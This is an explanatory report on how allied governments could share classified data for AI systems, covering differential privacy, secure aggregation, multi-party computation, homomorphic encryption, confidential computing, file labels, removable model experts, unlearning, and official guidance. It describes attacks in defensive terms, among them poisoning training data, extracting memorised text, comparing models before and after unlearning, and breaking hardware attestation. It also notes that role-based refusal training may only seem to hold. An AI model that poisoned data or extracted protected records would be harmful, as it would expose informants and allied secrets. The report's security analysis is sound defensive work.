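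| Policy | Secrets released | Harmless paragraphs withheld | Total cost at 50 per secret | Total cost at 200 per secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 500 | 0 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Follow the software | 50 | 1,045 | 3,545 | 11,045 |

Using the software is better than withholding everything unless releasing a secret does more than about 169 times as much harm as withholding a harmless paragraph. It might therefore be good enough for reports on fuel stocks, but not for reports that could expose an informant. If officers checked the 1,495 paragraphs that the software withholds, they could release the harmless ones, but they would not catch the 50 secrets among the paragraphs that the software releases.

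Withholding information does harm too, though the harm is harder to see. A warning that arrives late may be useless, and a coalition partner may plan without it. But the analyst who decides what to release doesn't suffer that harm, while he can lose his clearance or his job for releasing too much, as the Atlantic Council notes.

Obama's order takes the opposite approach to most American information. Officials should leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about classifying it, and choose the lower level if they doubt the level. But the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information from foreign governments causes damage. An American system that applied the lower label whenever there was doubt would therefore apply the wrong rule to the Norwegian paragraphs in its archive.

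## Can allies compute on data they cannot see?

Labels and disclosure officers control who receives a document or a model. Cryptography and special hardware can also protect data by letting partners compute a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden. The table lists the five main techniques.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The effect of any one record, up to a limit | Anyone who has the model | Patterns and facts that many records share |
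| Secure aggregation | Each partner's update | The coordinator and the other partners | The sum of the updates |
| Multi-party computation | Each partner's input | The other partners' servers | The result |
| Homomorphic encryption | The user's question and the answer | The server that runs the model | The model's weights, to the server's operator |
| Confidential computing | Data and programs in use | The machine's operator, unless he tampers with the hardware | The result |

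Of these techniques, only differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about its training data. The others protect data while the partners compute, so allies that train a model together may need to combine differential privacy with at least one of them.

### Differential privacy and the single record

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. As Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, state it, the following must hold for every set of possible results:

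probability with one dataset ≤ e^epsilon × probability with the other + delta

Here e is about 2.718. A small epsilon means strong protection, and delta is an allowance for failure.

If delta is zero, the definition directly limits what an enemy can learn about a record. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Americans trained a model on a certain radio message, which is odds of 1 to 9. With an epsilon of 1, nothing Russia learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than 2.718. The chance therefore rises to at most

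2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 9) ≈ 23 per cent

The limit becomes loose quickly as epsilon grows:

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A 10 per cent suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |

Even a small delta can allow whole records to leak. A program that published each record with probability delta would satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With a commonly chosen delta of 1 in 100,000, it would publish an average of two reports from an archive of 200,000. Ordinary training doesn't fail in this way, but a ministry should still choose a delta far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

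To train a model with differential privacy, developers change the training step. They calculate the gradient for each example separately and shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). They then add up the shortened gradients, add random noise and update the weights:

new weights = old weights − step size × (sum of shortened gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

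Shortening limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. A larger batch makes the model more accurate because the useful part of the sum grows with the number of examples while the noise stays the same.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 1 in 9 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some passages.

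The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6 per cent for a 2019 version of GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress.

A ministry could not copy this approach because its own archive would be too small. VaultGemma's batches averaged 518,000 sequences, and an archive of 200,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill less than half of one. The ministry would have to start from a public model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning.

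### Facts that appear in many reports

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, and a second copy of the same text counts as another sequence. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies, the limit on the change in the odds is a factor of e^(7 × 2), or about 1.2 million, which is so high that the guarantee offers almost no protection. The same problem arises when different reports state a fact in different words, such as the name of the Norwegian shipyard worker.

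In practice, noise can protect repeated secrets beyond the guaranteed level. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They then gave each of four small models the text before an address or number and checked whether the model supplied it.

Without protection, two of the four models revealed at least half of the items that appeared ten times. Shortening the gradients without adding noise raised the number of appearances needed to 20 for one model and 50 for the other. With noise and an epsilon of 5, none of the four revealed any items, even those that appeared 50 times. But the formal limit for 50 copies at that epsilon is e^250, which is too loose to guarantee protection, so a better attack than those tested might still succeed.

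The noise also keeps models from learning facts that users need. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment used only five facts for each frequency, but it shows the difficulty. The training method treats facts that must stay secret, such as an informant's name, the same way as facts that users need, such as a frigate's home port.

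Models trained with noise can make unsupported claims about things they failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that appeared after its original training. They then had it write articles on those products and used software to check the claims against Wikipedia. The software found support for 37.7 per cent of the claims when the model was fine-tuned without noise, and 31.6 per cent when it was fine-tuned with noise at an epsilon of 8, slightly below the 32.9 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims with noise, even at a looser epsilon of 16.

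Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for an assistant that has to answer questions about particular reports. A retrieval system can supply facts from those reports without training on them. Differential privacy is better suited to a target detector, which has to learn what thousands of similar pictures have in common and does not need the details of any one.

### Hiding a whole country's contribution

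Norway may want to hide that most of its photographs come from the Barents Sea, or that it contributed sonar data at all, as well as the individual photographs. To hide these facts, the partners would have to treat Norway's entire update as one record, limit its size and add enough noise to mask it.

Adding this noise reduces accuracy far more in a small alliance than in a large commercial network. If each update has a length of at most 1, one participant can change the average of 10,000 phones by about 1/10,000, but the average of five countries by about 1/5. The five countries therefore need 2,000 times as much noise in the average for the same protection. Phone companies can also strengthen the guarantee by picking a random sample of phones for each round, whereas all the countries in a small group normally take part every time.

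Liu and colleagues recommend protecting individual records instead. Each participant would choose its own epsilon and add noise before sending anything, which would also protect the records from a dishonest coordinator. Averaging cancels some of the noise because each participant's noise is independent. In one of their tests, on sensor readings of passing vehicles, joint training did better than separate training when noise was added. Without noise it did worse, because the participants' data differed.

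That recommendation makes sense for hospitals, which need to protect their patients and often take part publicly. Allies have a harder problem, because the secret may be where a navy patrols, and thousands of photographs can together reveal that even if each one is protected.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation hides each partner's update from the coordinator. Each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One partner adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up all the updates.

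Suppose the updates for one weight are 4 from Norway, 7 from Britain and 5 from the United States. Norway and Britain agree on 9, Norway and the United States on 3, and Britain and the United States on 2:

| Partner | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4 | + 9 − 3 | 10 |
| Britain | 7 | − 9 + 2 | 0 |
| United States | 5 | + 3 − 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The coordinator sees the masked numbers 10, 0 and 6 and learns only that the updates add up to 16. Real systems use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to take any value.

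A lost connection can make the sum wrong. If the American number never arrives, the coordinator gets 10 instead of 11, the actual sum of Norway's and Britain's updates. In practical systems, partners therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their masks beforehand, so that those who remain can remove the masks of anyone who drops out.

The calculation takes little computing power, but the protection depends on the partners not working together. If Norway and Britain share their updates with each other, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 16 to find the American update. With only two partners, either can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

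Secure aggregation also hides poisoned updates. If an intruder in Britain's network changed its value from 7 to 700, the number Britain sent would still look random. Partners can require a cryptographic proof that each update lies within an agreed range, but this would not stop changes small enough to stay within that range.

Thales, a French defence company, sells a joint training system called SaferLearn and says it detects poisoning early. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper by Thales engineers Addad, Blanchette and colleagues, gives no detection rates. It acknowledges that encrypting the updates does not stop the final model from leaking information about its training data, and recommends adding noise as well.

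Combining the two protections lets each partner add less noise. If five partners use secure aggregation, each can add noise with one fifth of the variance the total needs, because nobody sees an update on its own. But a partner that secretly adds no noise weakens the protection for everyone, and the masks also hide the missing noise.

### Splitting a secret between servers

Multi-party computation extends the idea from sums to whole calculations. The partners split each secret number into random-looking shares, and their servers calculate with them. In *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), two shares add up to the secret, with the sum wrapping around at a fixed number.

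If numbers wrap around at 100, Norway can split 37 into 82 and 55, because they add up to 137, which wraps around to 37. Britain can split 25 into 61 and 64 in the same way. The first server adds 82 and 61 to get 43, and the second adds 55 and 64 to get 19. The two results add up to 62, which is 37 + 25, but neither server has seen either number.

Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages. Before the calculation, they receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product. To multiply x by y, they reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random, and then use

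x × y = a × b + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)

If x is 6, y is 7, a is 4 and b is 5, this gives 20 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 42. The servers must never reuse a and b, because the differences between the revealed numbers would then expose the differences between the secrets.

Each ally can run one server. Norway's input, for example, then stays secret as long as its own server is secure, whatever the other allies do with their shares. But the usual fast methods assume that every server follows the rules, and methods that protect against cheating are slower.

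Neural networks need millions of these steps, and comparing two numbers takes more work than multiplying them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran BERT-base, a text-analysis model with 110 million weights, on 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds. GPT-Neo, an older text generator, took 5.1 seconds and used 65.7 gigabytes of single-use keys. A thousand such queries a day would need about 66 terabytes of new keys daily.

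Those times come from servers with a fast connection. Huang and colleagues estimated how distance affects an earlier system of the same type. At the same bandwidth, BERT-base took 2.3 seconds with almost no network delay and 34 seconds with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, roughly the delay across the Atlantic. Processing 128 queries together reduced the average to about 2.3 seconds per query, so the method is more practical for sorting an archive overnight than for answering an officer who is waiting.

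Large language models are slower still. The first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way needed about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Adding allies also slows the work. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four made two small networks 2.2 and 3.9 times slower, not counting the time to send messages.

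### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one server do the whole calculation on encrypted data. In a simplified example, a Norwegian officer hides 3 by adding a secret 100 and 5 by adding a secret 200. An American server adds 103 and 205 and returns 308. The officer then subtracts 300 to get 8, without revealing 3, 5 or 8 to the server.

Real schemes also allow multiplication and use much stronger encryption. Each operation adds a little error, so the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers regularly, which is slow. It also has to replace many of a model's functions with approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

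In autumn 2026, two groups at Shandong University in China published times for running Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on encrypted data. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a 128-token question in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

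An ordinary server reads a question of that length in a fraction of a second. These times also cover only reading the question, and the model has to run again for every token of its answer. Smaller models are closer to practical use. BERT-base ran in 15 seconds on one H100 and 4.9 seconds on eight (You et al.). Over long distances, this may already be faster than multi-party computation, which requires servers to exchange messages at every step.

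The system Fan and colleagues describe protects the Norwegian officer's question but not the American model, whose weights sit unencrypted on the server. The operator can also see how long the question is and how long the calculation takes. The protection assumes that the server follows the protocol, so a dishonest operator could return a false answer.

Logs help a model's owner notice an ally that is trying to extract training data, but encrypted questions leave nothing useful to log. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem for private queries in general. They suggest that owners authenticate users, limit the number of queries and check answers at the point where authorised users receive them. Checking answers would require the user's government to let them be inspected, and they may reveal as much as the questions did.

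### Trusting the processor

Confidential computing is the most practical of these options for a large model, because the processor works on unencrypted data at close to its normal speed. The processor encrypts a protected part of the memory and blocks the operating system and the administrator from reading it. Intel and AMD processors offer this, as do some of the graphics processors that run AI models.

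Before Norway sends photographs to such a machine in an American data centre, it has to check that the protection is real, using a method called attestation. When the program starts, the processor calculates the program's checksum and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. Norway checks the signature and compares the checksum with that of the program it approved. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the photographs.

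Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so Norway still has to examine the code. A model that leaves the protected area can reveal its training data like any other model. Addad and colleagues also warn that the technique makes users dependent on particular hardware vendors. For a European ally, the chip's manufacturer is usually American.

Attacks published since 2025 have weakened the guarantee. In autumn 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities presented Battering RAM. They got around the protection on Intel and AMD servers by placing a circuit board costing about $50 between the processor and its memory. A few weeks later, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which works on servers with newer memory and uses equipment costing less than $1,000.

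TEE.fail can recover the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report, so Norway would believe it was sending photographs to a protected machine while an ordinary program read them. TEE.fail also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors, because that protection relies partly on the main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable position for a commercial cloud, whose owner would risk its business by tampering with customers' machines. It is much less reassuring between governments, because the ally that hosts the server controls the building, employs the engineers and may have years to open the machine without anyone noticing.

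Chipmakers repair flaws that attackers can exploit through software. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany published StackWarp, an attack that let someone in control of an AMD server interfere with protected programs without touching the hardware. AMD has issued updates. Partners should therefore use attestation to check that the processor's software is up to date before they send data.

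Allies can use older methods against physical tampering. They could seal the machine's case, inspect it at random, and keep it in a room that can be opened only with staff from two countries present. Such a machine protects Norway well against a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator, but much less well against a determined host government.

### What defence laboratories have funded

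In *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, a study by the Estonian secure computing company Cybernetica, Bogdanov (2023) argues that these techniques reduce how much allies need to trust one another, because each keeps technical control over its data. He proposes two pilot projects. One would let allies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, at first between a few countries and eventually across NATO. The other would combine European and American health statistics, starting with low-risk totals.

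Several defence bodies have paid for related work. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Cybernetica worked on a standard format for such warnings in a project called VORMSI, which the Estonian and American defence ministries supervised. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded earlier projects on the secure computing the exchange would need. The US Navy's international research office funded PAI-MACHINE, which aims to build AI systems for allies on cryptographic protocols optimised by software. In Europe, the ECYSAP project is developing a shared picture of cyber threats.

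Bogdanov reports no speeds, error rates or security tests from any of these projects, and his company stands to gain if governments adopt the technology. His account is good evidence that defence ministries are interested, but not that the systems work at the scale they would need. He also points out practical obstacles. Each ally needs compatible computers under its own control, and when he wrote, no major cloud company offered a secure computing platform that worked across different providers. Existing military security standards were not written for these techniques.

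Thales describes a more concrete defence test, although this one tested an attack. It says its team reconstructed confidential training data from a model in a 2023 challenge run by the French defence procurement agency. Its paper does not give the model's size or the quality of the reconstruction.

Exchanging cyber warnings looks like the most realistic of the proposed uses. Estonia could ask whether an American agency had seen the same attacking server without either side showing its full list of server addresses. Comparing two lists takes far less computation than running a language model, so multi-party computation would be fast enough. But a match would still reveal to each side something about what the other monitors, and Estonia could learn more by submitting thousands of guessed addresses. The partners would have to limit the number of queries.

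## Can access rules and official guidance close the gaps?

Cryptography can hide data while allies compute with them, but someone still has to decide who may open a file and for what purpose. Armed forces are starting to build that decision into the files themselves, an approach called data-centred security. It works well for documents but much less well for models, because a model's weights do not keep the access labels of the files it learned from. Researchers have tried to restore these access rights by dividing models into parts.

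### Labels bound to files

Suppose Norway saves its submarine report in a data-centred format. The software writes a label with the classification and the countries that may read the report. It signs the label together with the report's checksum, so changing either invalidates the signature. It also encrypts the report with a random key, which a server in Norway controls. When a British analyst opens the file, his software sends the server proof of his nationality, clearance and task. The server releases the key only if these attributes match the label.

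The file can therefore travel over any network, and Norway has a record of every request. Norway can also refuse a request after granting earlier ones. However, a ship that expects to lose its link would need the key in advance, and Norway could not withdraw that key until the link returned.

Allies need a common way to write such labels. NATO's standard STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 defines how to attach it to data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes STANAG 4778 as a consistent way to categorise bindings "of various types and strengths". The strength matters because anyone who can edit a file can also change an unsigned label in its header. Signing the label makes such changes detectable.

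Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software, explains that the software always checks a label against a user's clearance but generally cannot compare one label with another. That check is enough to decide whether a British analyst may open a Norwegian file, but not to work out which label a product made from both countries' files should carry.

The Five Eyes have their own standard, ACP 240, which uses an encrypted file type called the Zero Trust Data Format. "Zero trust" means that being inside the network is not enough to gain access. The five countries and other allies were adopting the standard by October 2025, according to Virtru (2025), an American company that sells software for it. Virtru later reported that guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) also refers to the format.

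Allies tried data-centred sharing during Operation Highmast, the British carrier group's voyage to the Indo-Pacific in 2025. According to Virtru's *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240*, users' main complaint was that they still needed the old network-based systems for part of the mission. That suggests the new format was convenient. However, the account comes from a company with a product to sell, and it gives little evidence of how well the format would resist an attacker.

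### What training does to the protection

A training program has to read the report, so it requests the key as an analyst would. Norway's server records one request and releases the key. The program may then read the report several times, and thousands of people may later question the model. Because they don't need the key, their questions never reach Norway's server.

Norway could allow people to read the report but refuse keys for AI training. That rule works only if the American software reports its purpose accurately, because a program that has opened the file can pass the text to another program.

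A ministry can also encrypt the finished model and give it its own label. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the label covers the model as a whole, so any user allowed to open the model can query it about anything it has learned.

### One add-on for each group of readers

One way to restore finer control is to train the model to refuse users who lack the right clearance. However, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns, from its review of earlier work, that such models may appear to respect the limits but fail on real data or detailed policies. It is safer to keep the restricted knowledge in weights that the software can leave out.

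In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) controlled access to data with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a base model. They sorted about a million web pages into 21 access groups, one per website, and trained an adapter for each group without changing the base model. For every question, a selector ranks the adapters by relevance, the software excludes those the user may not use, and the best remaining one runs with the base model.

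To test the method, they gave the system the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability of the correct next token

A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means the model predicts the page's text better.

| Base model | Best add-on, all allowed | Best add-on, right one barred | Two add-ons mixed |
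|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Blocking the add-on trained on a page removed most of the system's information about that page. This is more reliable than training the system to refuse, because the weights still in use were not trained on the restricted pages. The selector is a small exception, because the researchers fitted it to samples from every group.

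The results in the last column are a problem for an alliance, whose analysts often need more than one country's data. A British analyst may use what Britain knows and what Norway has released to Britain, so a good answer will often need two add-ons. With three of the four base models, mixing two add-ons gave worse predictions than withholding the relevant one. However, the test put mixing at a disadvantage because each page came from a single group, and Fleshman and colleagues cite other work in which mixtures did well on unfamiliar subjects.

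The low figures also show how much the add-ons memorised during ten passes through the data. Fleshman and colleagues ran no extraction or membership attacks, so they did not measure what an authorised user or someone who stole a copy of an add-on could recover.

Separate add-ons also become expensive to maintain as roles and permission levels multiply (*Permit*, 2026). A five-country alliance with 31 release groups and three classification levels would need up to 93 add-ons, not counting any for need-to-know restrictions.

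The software also has to switch an add-on off completely. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested a design in which only a trusted permission record, not the user's text, decides which blocks of weights can run. They tried false claims of authority, missing permissions and other tricks, but no private block ran in any of the 96 cases where the software should have denied access. An ordinary add-on behind a similar gate still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off.

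Their guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the permission record, the weights or the machine. An ally that runs the model on its own servers can change all three, so it can turn a switched-off part back on. Partners therefore have to leave restricted parts out of the copy they send.

### Joint models with removable parts

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a larger model from parts that different owners can train without sharing their data. They started with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each owner copies some of that model's blocks and trains the copy, called an expert, on its own data alongside the public model, which stays fixed. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts also work fairly well with one another. A component called a router then selects which experts process each token.

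The researchers acted as seven data owners, with collections such as news, computer code and mathematics. The combined model averaged 52.4 across a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. They report a 41 per cent gain, although the combined model's average is only 24 per cent higher. About half of the gain came from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely handle.

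Keeping the data apart reduced performance somewhat. In a smaller test with four collections, the combined model scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing power, scored 51.5.

An owner can leave by removing its expert. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. For Norway, this is much better than ordinary joint training, which spreads the country's contribution through every weight.

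Shi and colleagues also measured what the experts leak. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the collection | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the collection alone | 1.6% |
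| Combined model with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

For an archive of 200,000 reports, 0.7 per cent would be 1,400 reports. The rate for a real archive could well be higher, because an expert trained on so little text would have far more room to memorise each report. The archive would contain only 200 million tokens, while the mathematics expert trained on 50 billion in three passes, which implies a collection of about 17 billion. A partner that holds the combined weights could also turn off the other experts, which might bring the leakage closer to that of the model trained alone. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

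The router also leaks information, because each owner supplies a list of numbers to help it choose. The list starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that this discloses the average of the private data, and proposes mixing in public documents to blur it. FlexOlmo adjusts the list during training, so partners don't receive the exact average. But if Norway's list stayed close to the embeddings of texts about submarines, partners could still tell that its archive is mostly about submarines.

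### What an ally can take back

If Norway leaves the alliance's AI project, its options depend on where its data went. It can stop issuing keys for its encrypted files, and its partners can delete its passages from a search index or remove its expert module from a joint model. If the partners trained a single model on everyone's files, they have to retrain it without the Norwegian ones. They also have to remove every American assessment that repeats a Norwegian paragraph, or the retrained model will learn the same facts from those.

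Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed less demanding methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust an existing model to make it forget. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which means the data no longer influence the weights, from suppression, which means the model no longer outputs certain content. People often confuse the two, but neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without the Norwegian report might still infer the sailing date from American intercepts, and a model that refuses to give the date may still contain it.

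Many of the unlearning methods that need less computing mainly suppress knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks on leading methods showed that they mostly hid knowledge that stayed in the model. One way to check is to make a model forget a set of facts, train it again on some of them and see whether the others return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger in which the recovery rate exceeded 88 per cent. Further training can undo the forgetting even when the material is harmless and unrelated.

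Full retraining does remove the data's influence, but it can help a partner that kept the old model. Wherever the two versions disagree, the difference points to what Norway withdrew. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an attack that scores each possible next token. At the setting they used for the smaller of their two models, the score is

score = (old model's probability)² ÷ new model's probability

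Suppose the old model gives the informant's name as Hansen with a probability of 20 per cent and as Larsen with a probability of 10 per cent. The new model still gives Hansen 20 per cent but Larsen only 1 per cent. Hansen scores 0.2 and Larsen scores 1, so the attacker chooses Larsen, even though the old model ranks that name second.

In one test on that smaller model, an attacker who knew the first half of each withdrawn text tried to recover the rest word for word. The attacker succeeded with 0.4 per cent of the texts using the new model, 10.1 per cent using the old one and 22.4 per cent using both. For a larger model that had memorised more, having both raised the rate only from 38.4 to 43.8 per cent. Withdrawing many files at once would offer little protection, because Wu and colleagues found that the amount of withdrawn data made little difference.

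Norway also has no easy way to check that its partners retrained the model. It could plant invented secrets in its files beforehand and look for them in the new model. Finding one would prove that the removal had failed, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it had worked, since the partners might have suppressed the secrets without retraining.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most relevant official advice is the joint guidance on AI data security that American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published on 22 May 2025. Canada's cyber agency did not co-author it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

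The NSA document recommends ten measures. Organisations should record where data came from, verify it with checksums and sign every revision. They should process data on trusted infrastructure, classify it and control access to it, encrypt it, and store it on certified devices. They should also use privacy techniques, delete data securely and assess risks regularly.

Its most detailed advice is on poisoning. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and replace the pictures there. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Dataset compilers can publish a checksum for each item so that users notice the change. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and one analysis found that this could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

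Later research has weakened two pieces of this advice. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen a poison. The agencies also treat slow changes in a model's performance as probably natural and abrupt ones as more likely an attack. But if an attacker shifted a joint model slightly in every round, the changes would look natural.

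On privacy, the document warns that model inversion can expose training data. It recommends masking sensitive details, differential privacy, federated learning, and multi-party computation for both training and use, and notes that the computing power these techniques need may limit them. It does not warn that the updates exchanged in federated learning can reveal the data they were computed from. Its guidance on deletion recommends wiping drives before reusing or discarding them, but does not mention trained models.

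The guidance is non-binding, and the agencies wrote it more for single organisations than for alliances. It therefore leaves open which countries may receive a model trained on several allies' data.

### American legislation in 2026

Congress may soon add some requirements. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which is not yet law. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme on automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Tools for this search an organisation's computers for sensitive files and check who can open them. They might find a stray copy of the Norwegian report in a training folder, but they are not designed to find what a model has memorised from it.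 Section 237 would provide for a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem".

A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could help the Pentagon notice a careless supplier, but Norway would benefit only if the Pentagon shared them.

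### Which routes the rules cover

The table compares the main routes with the available access controls and official rules.

| Route | What access controls can do | What official rules and guidance offer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant searches with the wrong rights | Check each file's label against the user | NATO labelling standards and ACP 240 |
| Prompt injection | Limit the files and actions within the agent's reach | General advice on monitoring inputs and outputs |
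| Combining harmless files | Little, because labels apply to one file at a time | The American compilation rule, if an official notices |
| Poisoned data | Signatures expose later changes, but not false originals | Detailed advice in the joint guidance |
| Stolen weights | Encryption, until someone loads the model | Advice on encryption and storage |
| Reconstruction from training updates | Nothing once a partner has the update | Advice to use multi-party computation |
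| Extraction from a shared model | Leave out the parts a partner may not have | Advice to use differential privacy, but no marking rule for weights |
| Comparing models from before and after a withdrawal | Nothing once a partner has copied the old model | Nothing |

No rule yet addresses the comparison in the last row. The United States could follow the joint guidance, wipe every drive that held the Norwegian report and still keep both models. Before handing over the report, Norway would need an agreement requiring its partners to record every model trained on it and every country with a copy, and to destroy the old versions if Norway withdraws. Even then, Norway could not be sure that every old version had been destroyed.

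## Should allies share less because of these risks?

An ally that cannot be sure of getting its secrets back could share less. Norway could withhold the submarine report so that no partner could search it, train on it or lose it, but Japan would then get no warning of the new sonar. The dispute over wider sharing is mostly about whether exposing such a report is worse than leaving an ally without the warning. AI complicates the dispute because it lets partners learn more from a shared archive but also leak more from it.

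### The case against withholding

*Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) argues that the United States withholds too much from its closest allies. Corbett is a former British intelligence officer who spent two years inside the American intelligence community, and Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe. They recommend removing the NOFORN marking entirely for Five Eyes representatives who work in American agencies. In the foreword, former US intelligence chief James Clapper accepts that sharing always carries some risk, but writes that "the greater risk lies in failing to develop a common intelligence picture".

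Corbett and Danoy's main historical example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official inquiry found that American agencies had failed to combine what they knew, partly because of barriers to sharing with one another and with allies. Corbett and Danoy think the rules still favour secrecy. One American directive encourages agencies to write reports that foreigners can receive, but allows sharing only when the United States can expect an identifiable benefit. A cautious agency can cite the directive to justify marking everything NOFORN. Routine requests for release can take seven working days, which discourages analysts with urgent information from asking.

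The evidence comes largely from interviews with former senior American officials, all of whom strongly favoured sharing. One doubted that allies could share too much, "as long as the appropriate security conditions are met". Those conditions are much harder to meet once a partner trains a model on the reports. Letting Britain train a model on a NOFORN report is a bigger step than letting a British liaison officer read it, so an argument for allowing the officer to read it does not automatically justify the training.

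The harm from withholding data is clearest in air defence. Goffus, the official behind NATO's cloud for Ukrainian data, said in November 2025 that members already had enough sensors to track many airborne threats but kept the data in incompatible systems, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). Link 16, the alliance's standard data link, mostly carries confirmed tracks. As ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* explains, each radar discards echoes it cannot identify, although combining echoes from several radars might have revealed a target.

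Suppose a small drone produces an echo on a radar 60 per cent of the time, while clutter produces one in the same place 1 per cent of the time. Each echo then multiplies the odds of a drone by 60. If those odds were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, a single echo raises the chance of a drone to only 0.6 per cent, so the operator ignores it. If three countries' radars all detect an echo and their errors are independent, the odds are

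60³ ÷ 10,000 ≈ 22 to 1

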